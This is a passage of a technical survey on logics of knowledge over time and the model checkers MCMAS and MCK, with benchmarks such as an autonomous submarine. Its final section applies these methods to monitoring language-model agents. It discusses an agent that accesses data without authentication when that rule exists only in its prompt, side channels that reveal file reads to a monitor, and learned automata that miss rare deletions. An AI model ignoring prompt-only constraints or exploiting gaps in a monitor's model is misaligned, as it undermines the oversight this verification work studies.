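All of these results assume that time advances in discrete steps. If events can happen at any real-valued time, the usual model is a timed automaton, which is a finite automaton with clocks that it can reset and compare with constants. Even opacity is undecidable for timed automata.

Checking a secrecy property such as G ¬K_a rejecting can require deciding whether an automaton accepts every word. An algorithm can decide this for finite automata by computing belief sets, but Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved in 1994 that no algorithm can decide it for timed automata.

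When time is continuous, one unit of time can contain any number of events. A timed word can therefore encode a Turing machine's computation by describing one configuration in each unit and repeating every unchanged symbol exactly one unit later. A timed automaton can find an error in such an encoding by guessing where it is and using clocks to check the distance between symbols, so one can build an automaton that accepts every word except correct encodings of halting computations. This automaton accepts all words exactly when the machine never halts, which means no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary timed automaton accepts all words. The encoding fails when time passes in discrete steps, because one unit then has room for only a fixed number of events.

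### Knowing what would have changed an outcome

Finkbeiner and Siber call a system explainable to an agent if the agent knows what would have changed an outcome. In their first hiring system, the applicant sees after each round which job (accounting, sales or IT) and gender the recruiter wanted, while in the second this stays hidden.

Suppose a woman applies for an IT job at step 2, but the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. An ordinary implication cannot express that she knows what would have helped. The formula K_a((sales ∧ female) → offer) is true in both systems because she knows that she did not apply for sales.

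Finkbeiner and Siber add the counterfactual operators of the philosopher David Lewis. The formula φ ◇→_a ψ means that if φ had been true, ψ might have been true. It holds at step k of a trace w if, among the traces where φ is true at step k, at least one of those most similar to w also has ψ true at step k. In the example, w' is at least as similar to w as w'' is if w'' differs from w everywhere that w' does. Only differences in the applicant's attributes and the recruiter's preferences count, so a changed offer does not make a trace less similar.

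The requirement is then

G(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→_a offer))

where the disjunction covers all pairs α, β of the applicant's attributes or their negations. Whenever there is no offer, the applicant must know of a specific change that would have led to one.

In the first system, the applicant knows after step 2 that the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. For every trace she considers possible, the most similar trace on which she applies for sales contains an offer, so the condition inside G is true at step 2.

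In the second system, she learns from the rejection only that the recruiter did not want a woman for IT. Five of the six possible preferences remain, and each requires a different application. Applying for sales would have helped if the recruiter wanted a woman for sales, but not if the recruiter wanted a woman for accounting. No choice of α and β works for all five, so the condition is false. She does know that *some* other application would have succeeded. Moving K_a in front of the disjunction expresses this weaker requirement, which is true at step 2 in both systems.

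The corrected formula has to begin the comparison at step 2, with the first round. At step 1 nobody has applied yet and no trace contains an offer, so a requirement that starts there fails in both systems.

Each agent can have its own similarity relation, which can exclude some traces. If it excludes traces in which the applicant's gender differs, only changes of job count as explanations. A woman rejected for an IT job because the recruiter wanted a man then has no explanation, even if she sees the recruiter's preferences. Finkbeiner and Siber also allow explanations outside the applicant's control. If nobody can qualify for accounting but the recruiter wants an accountant, the applicant may still know that a different preference would have led to an offer.

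Sometimes no trace is most similar. Suppose p is always true on the actual trace, and φ means that p is true only finitely often. Making p false from step 100 on satisfies φ, but making it false from step 101 on is a smaller change, and so on without end. Lewis's definition avoids this problem. The formula φ □→_a ψ, "if φ had been true, ψ would have been", is true at step k if

- φ is false at step k of every trace that the similarity relation allows, or
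- φ is true at step k of some allowed trace w', and φ → ψ is true at step k of every trace at least as similar as w'.

"Might" is then short for ¬(φ □→_a ¬ψ).

This definition assumes that any two traces can be compared for similarity, but here some cannot. On the trace ∅^ω, for example, adding p at step 1 and adding q at step 1 are different minimal changes. Lewis's definition makes (p ∨ q) □→_a p true at step 1, because one may choose the trace with p as w' and ignore the one with q. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore add a stricter version, which requires, for each allowed trace on which φ is true, a suitable w' at least as similar as that trace.

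The proof that model checking is decidable translates the logic into a first-order language whose variables stand for points. In this language, x < y means that y is a later point on the same trace as x, and E(x,y) means that x and y have the same step number. K_a φ is true at x if φ is true at every y such that E(x,y) holds and a's observations on the two traces agree up to that step. Counterfactuals also become quantifiers over points, because a temporal formula about three traces defines similarity.

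Every formula of this first-order language has an equivalent in HyperQPTL, which extends HyperLTL with quantifiers over propositions and has a model-checking algorithm. The resulting procedure is nonelementary, with a tower of exponentials that grows as counterfactuals and knowledge operators are nested more deeply. The exact complexity of the model-checking problem is open. The explainability requirements nest only one counterfactual inside one knowledge operator.

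### Gaining or losing a sensor

In LTLK, the set AP_a of propositions that agent a sees never changes, although in practice a user may receive a higher security clearance or a sensor may break. *Reasoning about Changes of Observational Power in Logics of Knowledge and Time* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2019) adds an operator Δ^o to CTL*K, which contains LTLK. Δ^o φ means that φ is true once the agent switches to observation o, where an observation determines which states the agent can tell apart.

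The agent remembers what it saw before the switch. Two histories look the same to it if they have the same length and, at each step, every observation in use gives the same result on both. At the step of the switch, both the old and the new observation are in use. The switch therefore removes from the belief set every state on which the new observation gives a different result than on the actual state.

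A small system with two clearance levels, o₁ and o₂, shows why this matters for security. The system follows one of three branches, and a secret p is true only at the end of branch 2. A user with o₁ cannot tell branch 1 from branch 2, and a user with o₂ cannot tell branch 2 from branch 3.

| Clearance on branch 2 | Branches the user considers possible at the end | Does the user know p? |
|---|---|---|
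| o₁ throughout | 1 and 2 | no |
| o₂ throughout | 2 and 3 | no |
| o₁, then o₂ at the last step | 2 | yes |

Each clearance level is safe on its own, but EF Δ^{o₂} K p is true for a user who starts with o₁, which means the user can reach a point where switching to o₂ lets them know p. A system with this structure should not let users change levels.

The Δ operator can express properties that CTL*K cannot. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* compares this system with a variant in which the final states of branches 1 and 2 also look the same under o₂. In the variant, switching to o₂ at the end reveals nothing, so EF Δ^{o₂} K p is false. But every formula without Δ has the same truth value in both systems, even if a second agent always uses o₂. That agent saw the difference between branches 1 and 2 one step earlier and remembers it, so making the final states look the same doesn't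 affect what it knows.

For a monitor that may lose sensor i, the requirement is

Δ^o AG((K c₁ ∨ K c₂) ∧ (fail_i → Δ^{o_i} AG(K c₁ ∨ K c₂)))

where o uses all the sensors and o_i all except sensor i. The monitor must always know which of two conditions holds, and this must remain true after the sensor fails. A system can satisfy this requirement even if the remaining sensors would not have been enough from the start, because sensor i may supply a crucial reading before it fails.

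Barrière and colleagues assume that, when there are several agents, every agent notices each change of observation. Otherwise agent b could have a false belief about what agent a knows, which would violate K_b φ → φ, the principle that whatever b knows is true.

For agents without memory, adding Δ, the operator for changes of observation, leaves model checking PSPACE-complete. For perfect recall, the direct algorithm takes exponential time for one agent and k-fold exponential time for formulas with k nested knowledge operators, but these are only upper bounds. One can eliminate Δ by copying the model once for each observation and turning each change of observation into a move between copies, which multiplies the model's size only by the number of observations. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano later showed that checking CTL*K takes polynomial memory at alternation depth 1, so checking the extended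 logic for one agent also takes polynomial memory, which improves on the exponential bound.

### Regular expressions

LTL cannot express that something is true at every second step, and adding knowledge operators does not, in general, make this expressible. In *Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against LDLK Specifications*, Kong and Lomuscio replace the temporal operators with regular expressions. The formula [ρ] φ means that φ is true after every stretch of the trace that starts now and matches ρ. The formula ⟨ρ⟩ φ means that φ is true after at least one such stretch.

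In the example of two trains that share a tunnel, the formula

[(true; true)*] tunnel₁

requires train 1 to be in the tunnel at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The expression "true; true" matches any two steps, and the star allows any number of repetitions. Putting K_c in front of the formula requires the controller c to know this. Regular expressions can also contain knowledge operators. For example, a formula can require train 2 to stay out of the tunnel until it knows that train 1 will eventually enter.

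Under observational semantics, model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete, the same as for LTLK. The algorithm finds the states in which each knowledge subformula is true, then replaces the subformula with a new proposition. This works because, under these semantics, what an agent knows depends only on its current local state. Under synchronous perfect recall, the algorithm would need belief sets.

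For a single parity condition, changing the model may be simpler than changing the language. If a hidden proposition "odd" is true at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, the LTLK formula G(odd → tunnel₁) expresses the requirement that tunnel₁ be true at every odd step.

### Fixed points

The epistemic μ-calculus defines sets of points by recursion. νZ.φ describes the largest set Z of points that satisfies Z = φ, where φ may refer to Z. For example, νZ.(p ∧ AX Z) means that p is true now and every next point is also in Z, so p is always true on every continuation.

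The formula can also place Z inside a knowledge operator. Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013), in *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, use this to describe strategies:

νZ. ⋁_α K_a(p ∧ ⋀_β [α,β] Z)

At each point in Z, agent a knows that p is true and has an action α that it knows will lead to another point in Z, whatever actions β the others choose. Agent a can therefore keep p true forever and always knows which action to take. LTLK can describe what happens on given traces but has no operator for choosing actions.

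This freedom makes model checking undecidable under synchronous perfect recall, because the formula νZ.(φ ∧ K_a Z ∧ K_b Z) expresses common knowledge of φ between a and b. Bozianu and colleagues obtain a decidable fragment by requiring, roughly, that whenever recursion passes through the knowledge of two agents, one of them sees every proposition the other sees.

If b sees everything that a sees, any two traces that look the same to b also look the same to a. Every trace that can be reached through a chain of either agent's uncertainty is therefore one that a already considers possible, so common knowledge between a and b is just what a knows. The fragment includes the strategy formula above, which refers to only one agent's knowledge. Model checking for the fragment is still nonelementary, because its formulas can nest knowledge operators arbitrarily deep.

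### Quantifying over traces directly

K_a quantifies over traces implicitly, through a's observations. HyperLTL instead names traces with variables, and p[x] means p is true on trace x at the current step. In a HyperLTL formula, all quantifiers come at the start. HyperCTL* also allows quantifiers after temporal operators, but these range only over traces that share the current trace's past.

Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, prove that neither approach includes the other. The HyperLTL formula

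∃x ∃y. p[x] U (p[x] ∧ ¬p[y] ∧ X G(p[x] ↔ p[y]))

means that p is true on some trace x up to a step at which it is false on another trace y, and that x and y agree about p forever afterwards. LTLK cannot express this, and neither can CTL*K. Knowledge operators compare observations made up to the current step, but they cannot follow two traces side by side into the future.

LTLK can also express properties that HyperCTL* cannot. Suppose agent a sees nothing. The LTLK formula X F K_a ¬p then means that there is a step after the first at which p is false on every trace. HyperCTL* cannot express this. A quantifier at the start of the formula fixes its trace before F fixes the step, and a quantifier after F does not cover traces that split off earlier.

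For both directions, Bozzelli and colleagues construct two finite models for each number n. The formula from one logic tells the two models apart, but no formula of the other logic with size below n does. (In the proof for HyperLTL, the CTL*K formulas first need a special form, which can square their size.)

Adding past operators and a more general quantifier to HyperCTL* unifies the two approaches. The quantifier ∀^G y ranges over all traces at the current step, whatever their past. K_a φ on trace x then becomes

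∀^G y. (H(x and y look the same to a) → φ on y)

Bozzelli and colleagues translate every CTL*K formula this way in linear time, using only two trace variables. The new logic can express everything that either of the old ones can.

It can also express distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members combined their observations. The formula requires x and y to look the same to every member of the group. In the earlier startup test with two channels, the observers immediately have distributed knowledge of a failure, although neither ever learns of it alone. No combination of individual knowledge operators can express distributed knowledge in general.

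Model checking for the unified logic is h-EXPSPACE-complete for formulas with "strong alternation depth" at most h. This depth starts at 1 and increases with each switch between "for all" and "there is". A temporal operator directly before a quantifier can also count as a switch. For example, G counts before "there is" but not before "for all". If every quantifier is "there is", model checking needs one exponential less space.

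The first-order language that Finkbeiner and Siber use for counterfactuals also contains LTLK and HyperLTL. For detecting faults or keeping secrets, the main advantage of LTLK is that a single operator, K_a, has the comparison of observations built in, and the belief-set construction provides a specialised algorithm for it.

### Describing information events

Dynamic epistemic logic starts from a single situation, rather than a fixed set of traces, and describes how events change what agents know. An event model lists the possible events, the conditions under which each can happen, and which events each agent can tell apart. An update combines every possible situation with every event that can happen in it. An agent cannot tell two of the resulting pairs apart if it cannot tell their situations apart and cannot tell their events apart.

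This approach can model the earlier example with the hidden fact h. The signal is an event that can happen only if h is true, and its absence is an event that can happen only if h is false. Agent b can tell these two events apart, but agent a cannot. The update leaves two situations, one with h and the signal and one with neither. Only b can tell them apart, so the agents know the same things as in the temporal model.

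This approach is convenient when the main subject is an information event, such as a public announcement or a private message. A basic formula names each event, so a statement about all future steps needs additional operators. Each update can also multiply the number of situations by the number of events.

In 2009, Johan van Benthem, Jelle Gerbrandy, Tomohiro Hoshi and Eric Pacuit identified the conditions under which the two approaches generate the same models. The main requirements on a temporal model are synchrony, perfect recall and "no miracles", along with a condition that only facts and agents' knowledge determine which events can happen. "No miracles" means that if an agent cannot tell two histories apart, and cannot tell apart the events that follow them, it still cannot tell the histories apart after those events.

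In the basic version, events also cannot change the basic facts. Extended versions allow this.

LTLK under synchronous perfect recall meets all three requirements. If each letter of a trace counts as an event, agent a cannot tell two histories apart at step k + 1 exactly when it could not tell them apart at step k and the new letters give it the same observation, which is also the rule for updates. Reproducing a system model requires events that can change facts and whose conditions can refer to the automaton's state.

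Clock semantics does not meet the requirements because it can bring back a history that the agent has ruled out, which an update never does. At step 4, the robot with only a clock again considers position 1 possible, although one step earlier it had ruled out every history leading there.

Accepting states also let a language exclude an infinite trace whose finite beginnings are all possible, which updates cannot do because they build histories one event at a time. The language S4 from the diagnosis examples excludes such a trace, in which an error occurs and the observer then sees p forever. Updates can generate all the finite histories of S4, but they then allow this trace too, which changes the requirement G(e → F K_a P e) from true to false.

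## Software for checking knowledge over time and its measured performance

The two main tools for checking knowledge over time are MCMAS, from Imperial College London, and MCK, from the University of New South Wales. Both take a description of the agents and their environment, build the system model and check formulas on it. Neither covers all of LTLK under synchronous perfect recall, so the requirements a designer can check depend on how much the agents are assumed to remember.

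### What each tool supports

MCMAS reads programs in ISPL, a language in which the designer specifies each agent's local states and actions, when it may take each action, and how its state changes. MCMAS uses observational semantics, which means that an agent knows whatever its current local state implies. In MCK, the designer marks the variables that an agent can observe and names a memory assumption in front of each formula. UNSW's *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014) lists the formulas that MCK accepts under each assumption.

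| What the agents remember | MCMAS | MCK |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | CTLK | CTL*K, which includes LTLK |
| Current observation and clock | not supported | G φ or X^n φ, where φ has no temporal operators; any nesting of X and knowledge |
| Synchronous perfect recall | not supported | G φ or X^n φ, where φ has no temporal operators and only one agent's knowledge; any nesting of X and several agents' knowledge |
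| Asynchronous perfect recall | not supported | G φ, where φ has no temporal operators and only one agent's knowledge |

Kong and Lomuscio's extension of MCMAS replaces CTL with linear dynamic logic, the logic of regular expressions over time, so it also covers LTLK without past operators. It keeps observational semantics.

MCK has no past operators either, but a designer can often rewrite a requirement to fit the table. For example, bounded detection, G(e → X^D K_a P e), has temporal operators inside G, which the designer can replace by adding hidden variables to the model. One variable records whether an error has ever occurred, and D others record whether one occurred at each of the last D steps. The requirement then becomes G(e_D → K_a occurred), where e_D means that an error occurred exactly D steps ago. MCK accepts this under synchronous perfect recall. The secrecy requirement G ¬K_a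 P s needs only one extra variable.

Eventual detection, G(e → F K_a P e), does not fit, because F stays inside G. The designer can instead store the agent's belief set in the model and check the formula under observational semantics. The language S4 has three belief sets, so this takes two bits.

Translating a model into a tool's language can introduce errors. The MCK manual includes a script for the robot on the track, with positions 0 to 7 and a program that halts once the sensor reads 3 or more. Its formula, G(reading ≥ 3 ↔ K_r goal), requires the reading to be 3 or more exactly when the robot knows that goal holds. A similar-looking program, which loops while the reading is below 3 and then halts, behaves differently because leaving the loop takes one step. If the sensor first reads 3 when the robot is at position 4, the robot is at position 5 when it issues the halt.

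### Releases and maintenance in 2026

In December 2026, Imperial College London's *Software* still listed MCMAS, its extension for linear dynamic logic, and a compiler that injects faults into ISPL programs. According to the college, the latest public release of MCMAS is version 1.3.0, whose graphical interface requires Java 7, released in 2011. The lab classes the extension as experimental, and Kong and Lomuscio built it on the older version 1.2.2.

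MCK's first version appeared in 2003. Its web interface, UNSW's *MCK*, runs version 1.1.0, which the 2014 manual describes as a prototype. The home page, UNSW's *Model Checking Knowledge*, also links to examples for a version with an extended scripting language. A project that adopts either tool should therefore expect research software with little assurance of regular updates.

### Decision diagrams

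A model with 100 yes-or-no variables can have 2^100 states, far too many to list. A tool can instead represent a set of states as a Boolean function that gives 1 for states in the set and 0 for others. A binary decision diagram stores this function as a graph. To evaluate the function, the tool starts at the top of the graph, reads the variables in a fixed order, and follows the branch that matches each value until it reaches 0 or 1. Branches that lead to the same results share their nodes.

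Sharing can let a small diagram represent a huge set. For example, there are 2^49, or about 5.6 × 10^14, combinations of 50 bits in which an even number of bits are 1. The diagram only has to record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, so it needs one node for the first bit and two for each later bit, 99 in total.

The order of the variables can greatly affect the size of the diagram. Suppose a set contains the states in which two 20-bit numbers are equal. If the diagram alternates between the bits of the two numbers, it needs three nodes for each pair of bits, or 60 in total. If it tests all the bits of the first number before those of the second, it needs a separate node for every possible first number, which is more than a million.

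To find all reachable states, the tool combines a diagram of the initial states with a diagram of the transitions. This produces one diagram of all the states that are one step away. The tool adds these states to the set and repeats the operation, processing the entire set at once each round, until it finds no new states.

Computing knowledge under observational semantics takes only a few more operations. The tool takes the reachable states where φ is false, adds every state in which agent a has the same observation as in one of them, and removes the result from the full set. Agent a knows φ in the states that remain. Huang and van der Meyden point out that, as with belief sets, the tool must leave out states from which no path meets the fairness conditions.

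For clock semantics, MCK computes the set of states possible at each step and applies the same method within that set. Perfect recall is harder. To check G φ, MCK has to list all the belief sets that the agent can reach one by one, even though it stores each set as a diagram. Huang and van der Meyden consider this unlikely to be practical when there are many belief sets.

### Bounded model checking

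Bounded model checking searches for a counterexample of limited length without computing the reachable states. MCK first looks for one that uses run fragments of length 1, then length 2, and so on up to a limit the user sets. For each length, it writes a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample of that length exists. It then passes the formula to PicoSAT, a satisfiability solver, which searches for variable values that make it true.

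For a formula with knowledge operators, the counterexample consists of several run fragments. For example, the formula G(e → X K_a occurred) requires agent a to detect an error within one step. It fails on the language S1, where r appears two steps after an error. A counterexample of length 2 has one run starting {p,e} {p} and another starting {p} {p}. Agent a sees p twice on both runs, but an error has occurred only on the first. Detection within two steps is true on S1, so the solver finds no counterexample at any length. When MCK reaches the limit, it has ruled out short counterexamples but has not proved the requirement.

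The method works only for formulas in which negation applies only to basic facts and every operator that ranges over runs or points is universal, as K_a is. Under observational semantics, MCK's bounded model checker accepts LTLK formulas of this kind. Under clock semantics or synchronous perfect recall, it accepts the temporal operators X and G but not F or U. It does not support asynchronous perfect recall.

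These restrictions exclude the secrecy requirement G ¬K_a P s because it negates a knowledge operator. A few run fragments are not enough to refute it, since that takes a whole belief set. Bounded model checking therefore suits early debugging of detection requirements, while decision diagrams can also prove them.

### Measurements from 2007 to 2017

An early benchmark was the dining cryptographers problem. Three cryptographers want to find out whether one of them or the US National Security Agency paid for their dinner, without revealing which cryptographer paid. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only the two of them see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they see are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid.

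The requirement is that if the number is odd, a cryptographer who did not pay knows that one of the others did, but not which one. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) reports that model checking works for eight or more cryptographers, with about 10^36 states.

The formula would still hold if a cryptographer were 99 percent sure who had paid. MCK can check the stronger requirement that the other two are equally likely to have paid. It uses a separate algorithm that checks probabilities after a fixed number of steps, under clock semantics or synchronous perfect recall.

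In 2017, Kong and Lomuscio tested their extension of MCMAS on a puzzle about N prisoners and a light bulb. Guards interrogate the prisoners one at a time in a room with the bulb, and the prisoners can communicate only through the bulb's state. One prisoner, the counter, counts how many others have signalled with the bulb and announces when everyone has been interrogated. The tests ran on virtual machines with two 2.70 GHz processors and 16 GB of memory.

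The first formula requires that whenever the counter makes the announcement, he knows that everyone has been interrogated. It can be written in both CTLK and linear dynamic logic, which allows a comparison with standard MCMAS. The second formula, which requires a regular expression, rules out runs on which the bulb repeatedly stays off for two steps and on for two steps until the counter knows that the prisoners will go free. For every N, the first formula is true and the second is false. The times are in seconds.

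| Prisoners | Finding the reachable states | First formula, MCMAS | First formula, extension | Second formula, extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 37 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 23 |
| 30 | 287 | 0.98 | 2.5 | 311 |
| 40 | 1,854 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 1,128 |
| 50 | 4,082 | 12.7 | 28 | 7,619 |

With 50 prisoners, the model has 2.19 × 10^25 reachable states. Finding them takes 68 minutes, after which checking the first formula takes less than half a minute in either tool. Checking the second takes more than two hours. Memory use stays below 272 MB throughout.

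The way the tool handles the formula can matter more than the size of the model. The extension checked the first formula for five prisoners in 0.011 seconds with optimisations, but had not finished after a day without them. The most important optimisation directly computes where a part of the formula without temporal operators is true, then treats that part as a single proposition. Without this step, the tool builds a much larger automaton. Kong and Lomuscio also found that the extension handles large models well, but not long formulas.

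These times are weak evidence of performance under perfect recall, because the counter's memory is part of his local state and the tool never computes belief sets.

### Self-diagnosis in an underwater vehicle

Autosub6000 is an autonomous submarine that surveys the ocean floor at depths of several thousand metres. It can travel 1,000 km and has worked under Antarctic ice, out of contact with its ship and beyond rescue. In 2011, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues used MCMAS to check whether the submarine's components can recognise faults and respond to them (*Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*).

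The work started from an engineering model in Simulink and Stateflow, two standard design tools, built from the vehicle's existing design with the help of its engineers. The model file had 15,000 lines. A compiler turned a discrete version of the model into an ISPL program with 27 agents, including mission control, the battery monitor, the echosounder, the obstacle-avoidance components, the ocean environment and a human on the ship.

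A second compiler injected 13 faults chosen with the engineers, such as low battery power and an avoidance manoeuvre that lasts too long. For each fault, it added faulty behaviour to the affected agent and created a new agent to control when the fault occurs. It kept the correct behaviour in the model, so the same formulas could cover both healthy and faulty runs.

The resulting model had about 4.7 × 10^10 reachable states, out of 6.2 × 10^27 possible combinations of local states. MCMAS checked 85 formulas in just under two hours, using about 203 MB of memory on a 3.2 GHz machine.

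One formula concerns a state in which mission control ends the mission early. Five faults can lead to it: low power and four kinds of failure in obstacle avoidance. With m for mission control, the formula is

AG(ended → K_m(low ∨ fail₁ ∨ … ∨ fail₄) ∧ ¬K_m low ∧ ¬K_m fail₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬K_m fail₄)

MCMAS found it true. Whenever mission control is in this state, it knows that one of the five faults has occurred, but never which one. Since whatever an agent knows is true, this state also never occurs without such a fault. Ezekiel and colleagues present the result as evidence that mission control can diagnose these faults. However, the result also shows that mission control cannot use its local state to respond differently to a low battery and a failed manoeuvre. A log of earlier messages might distinguish the two, but MCMAS does not check what an agent could infer from a log outside its local state.

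Other formulas describe how knowledge passes from one component to the next. Once the echosounder knows that there is an object ahead, the avoidance component always comes to know that it has to avoid an obstacle. The timer for the manoeuvre then comes to know this too, as do three other components that help steer the vehicle to a safe distance. MCMAS verified all of these formulas. It also verified a purely temporal formula that requires the mission to end when the battery runs low and the vehicle does not appear faulty to the human observer.

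The bugs that Ezekiel and colleagues report were in their model and came from minor mistakes they made while analysing the design. They corrected the model and checked the same formulas again. The positive results therefore apply to the vehicle only as far as the discrete model matches it, and only for the 13 faults they injected.

### Newer measurements on consensus protocols

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) reports more recent measurements for MCK. It studies protocols in which a group of agents must agree on a value although some of them may be faulty. Each agent starts with a preferred value, and the agreed value must be one of these. In one version of the problem, all non-faulty agents must decide in the same round. They can decide on a value as soon as they have a form of common knowledge that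 some agent started with it.

In theory, agents learn the most when they send each other everything they know in every round, but their records then grow too large to be practical. Alpturer and colleagues instead studied protocols in which agents send less, and checked whether the agents decide as early as their information permits. They varied the number of agents, the number that could be faulty and the number of possible values. Faulty agents could crash or fail to send some messages.

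Using MCK, Alpturer and colleagues found several published protocols in which agents could decide earlier without exchanging more information. MCK also generated improved protocols automatically by working out which conditions on an agent's local state amount to the required knowledge. Alpturer and colleagues conclude that both tasks are feasible for small models and offer their running times as a benchmark for other tools. They describe the protocols that MCK generated for small groups but do not prove that the same rules are optimal for all group sizes.

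## Applying the method to learned systems and language-model agents

Ezekiel and colleagues could check Autosub6000 because engineers had designed its components and could describe them in a finite model. A trained neural network has no such description. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and its inputs can be camera images or texts of almost any length. The same difficulty arises with language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model choose each action, such as a search, a file edit or a message to the user. Researchers have to determine which traces are possible before they can check what such a system knows, or what a monitor can know about it.

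### Three sources of a finite model

Much of a language-model agent is an ordinary program around the network, so a designer can write the formal model by hand. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes this program with transition rules that read and write named memory cells. One rule sends the contents of the input cell to the language model and stores the reply in the output cell. After a tool call, the tool's output becomes part of the next input. The language model appears only as a function from strings to strings.

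To get a finite automaton from such rules, the designer can replace this function with a free choice among the available tools. If the rules describe the program correctly, anything the network does then matches some path of the automaton. However, an observer can infer only what the program enforces. Suppose the program refuses all data access until the user has authenticated. Then G(access → K_a P auth) holds for a monitor a that sees only data accesses, whatever the language model writes. If the authentication requirement is only in the prompt, the automaton includes traces on which the language model accesses data without first authenticating the user, and the formula is false. A designer who deletes these traces because the language model usually follows the prompt is relying on a guess about the network.

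Writing the model and the formula also introduces errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and verifying the plans of language-model agents. When language models translated plain English into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning. The review gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

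For a neural controller with numerical inputs, an algorithm can compute an abstraction that is guaranteed to cover all real behaviour. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) studies controllers that round their inputs to coarse values and choose from finitely many actions. Rounding divides the input space into cells, and the controller chooses the same action throughout a cell. The analysis represents the possible states as boxes, each inside one cell, and repeatedly computes which boxes the system could reach next. The result contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

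*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) gives the general condition for a sound abstraction, which is that every real trajectory has an abstract path that stays in the matching cell at every step. If all abstract paths from a cell satisfy an LTL formula, so do all real trajectories that start there. Checking knowledge also requires the matching path to give the agent the same observations. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers several networks with internal memory in an uncertain environment, as long as piecewise-linear constraints can describe the whole system. These methods verify temporal properties, so a designer would have to add observation functions to check knowledge.

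The third source is a log of past behaviour. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turned the logs of language-model agents into automata in three steps. They first replaced each message with a short label, such as the name of the tool it calls, and arranged the label sequences in a tree. They then merged all nodes reached by the same label. Finally, they deleted every merged transition that occurred only once in the log, unless it was the only way to continue. On twelve public datasets, this produced automata with 7 to 43 states, each in under a second.

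These automata could replay almost every step of held-out logs. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a single automaton built from the logs of four language models replayed all four perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of actions more than the choice of language model. But it is impossible to prove from a finite log that its automaton is complete, because the system may also produce traces that the log doesn't contain.

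### What an inexact model does to the verdict

Let R be the set of traces the real system can produce. Suppose first that L(M) contains all of R and some extra traces, and that φ contains no knowledge operators. If K_a φ is true in the model at step k of a real trace w, then φ is true at step k of every trace in L(M) that agent a cannot tell apart from w. These include every such trace in R, so a also knows φ in the real system. Extra traces can therefore only make the model understate what a knows. Merging observations that a can distinguish has the same effect.

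A claim of ignorance does not carry over in this way, because the lookalike trace that makes ¬K_a φ true may be one of the extra traces.

Two traces are enough to show both kinds of error. A monitor a sees when a language-model agent's reply is slow, but not which files it reads:

- w₁ = {read} {slow} ∅ ∅ …
- w₂ = ∅ {slow} ∅ ∅ …

On w₁ the agent reads a confidential file and its next reply is slow. On w₂ the reply is slow for some other reason.

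Suppose the model contains both traces, but only w₁ can really happen. In the model, the secrecy requirement G ¬K_a P read is true, because a can never rule out w₂. In reality, every slow reply follows a file access, so a knows about the access and the requirement is false. The claim that a knows P slow at step 2 is true both in the model and in reality.

Now suppose the model contains only w₁, but both traces can happen. In the model, a knows that P read at step 2. On w₂, a monitor built from this model would report a file access that did not happen. On w₁, its report would be true, but a would still not know it, because a's observations are also compatible with w₂.

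| Traces in the model | "a knows φ" | "a does not know φ" |
|---|---|---|
| exactly the real ones | reliable | reliable |
| all real ones and some extra | reliable | may be wrong |
| only real ones, some missing | may be wrong | reliable at points in the model |
| some extra, some missing | may be wrong | may be wrong |

The third row makes even incomplete logs useful, because a log can refute a claim of knowledge, although it cannot establish one. Suppose an error occurs in one logged run but not in another, and a's observations are the same in both until D steps after the error. These two runs refute the claim that a detects the error within D steps, whatever else the system can do.

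When a model includes traces that the real system can't produce, a failed detection check may be a false alarm. The designer then has to find out whether both traces in the counterexample can occur and, if not, refine the model. Bollig uses the term "gray box" for a model that deliberately leaves details open, and warns that a verdict reached before the system runs can mislead because some of the model's executions may be impossible in reality. An alternative is to monitor the system as it runs, since each observation rules out more of these executions.

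### Errors in learned automata

The automata of Cho and colleagues belong in the last row of the table. Merging states adds traces. In their example, a log contains user, search, edit, search, execute. Both searches become one state, so the automaton also allows user, search, execute. If the logged sequence were the only possible one, a monitor that sees only the execute step and doesn't count steps would know at that step that an edit had taken place. With the merged automaton, it doesn't know this. The automaton also allows the agent to alternate between searching and editing forever, so a requirement of eventual detection can fail even if the real program always stops.

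Deleting rare transitions removes traces, and a finite log leaves out others. This matters for safety, where rare actions are often the ones of interest. Suppose an agent once went straight from a search to deleting a file. The learned automaton may lack this transition, and a monitor that relies on the automaton would be wrongly credited with knowing that no deletion had followed the search.

Cho and colleagues calculate how many traces are enough for every transition to appear in the log at least once. If the traces are independent and each of the r transitions occurs in a trace with probability at least p, then (1/p) · ln(r/δ) traces suffice with probability 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 traces. If some transitions occur in only one trace in a million, the number rises to about 6.9 million.

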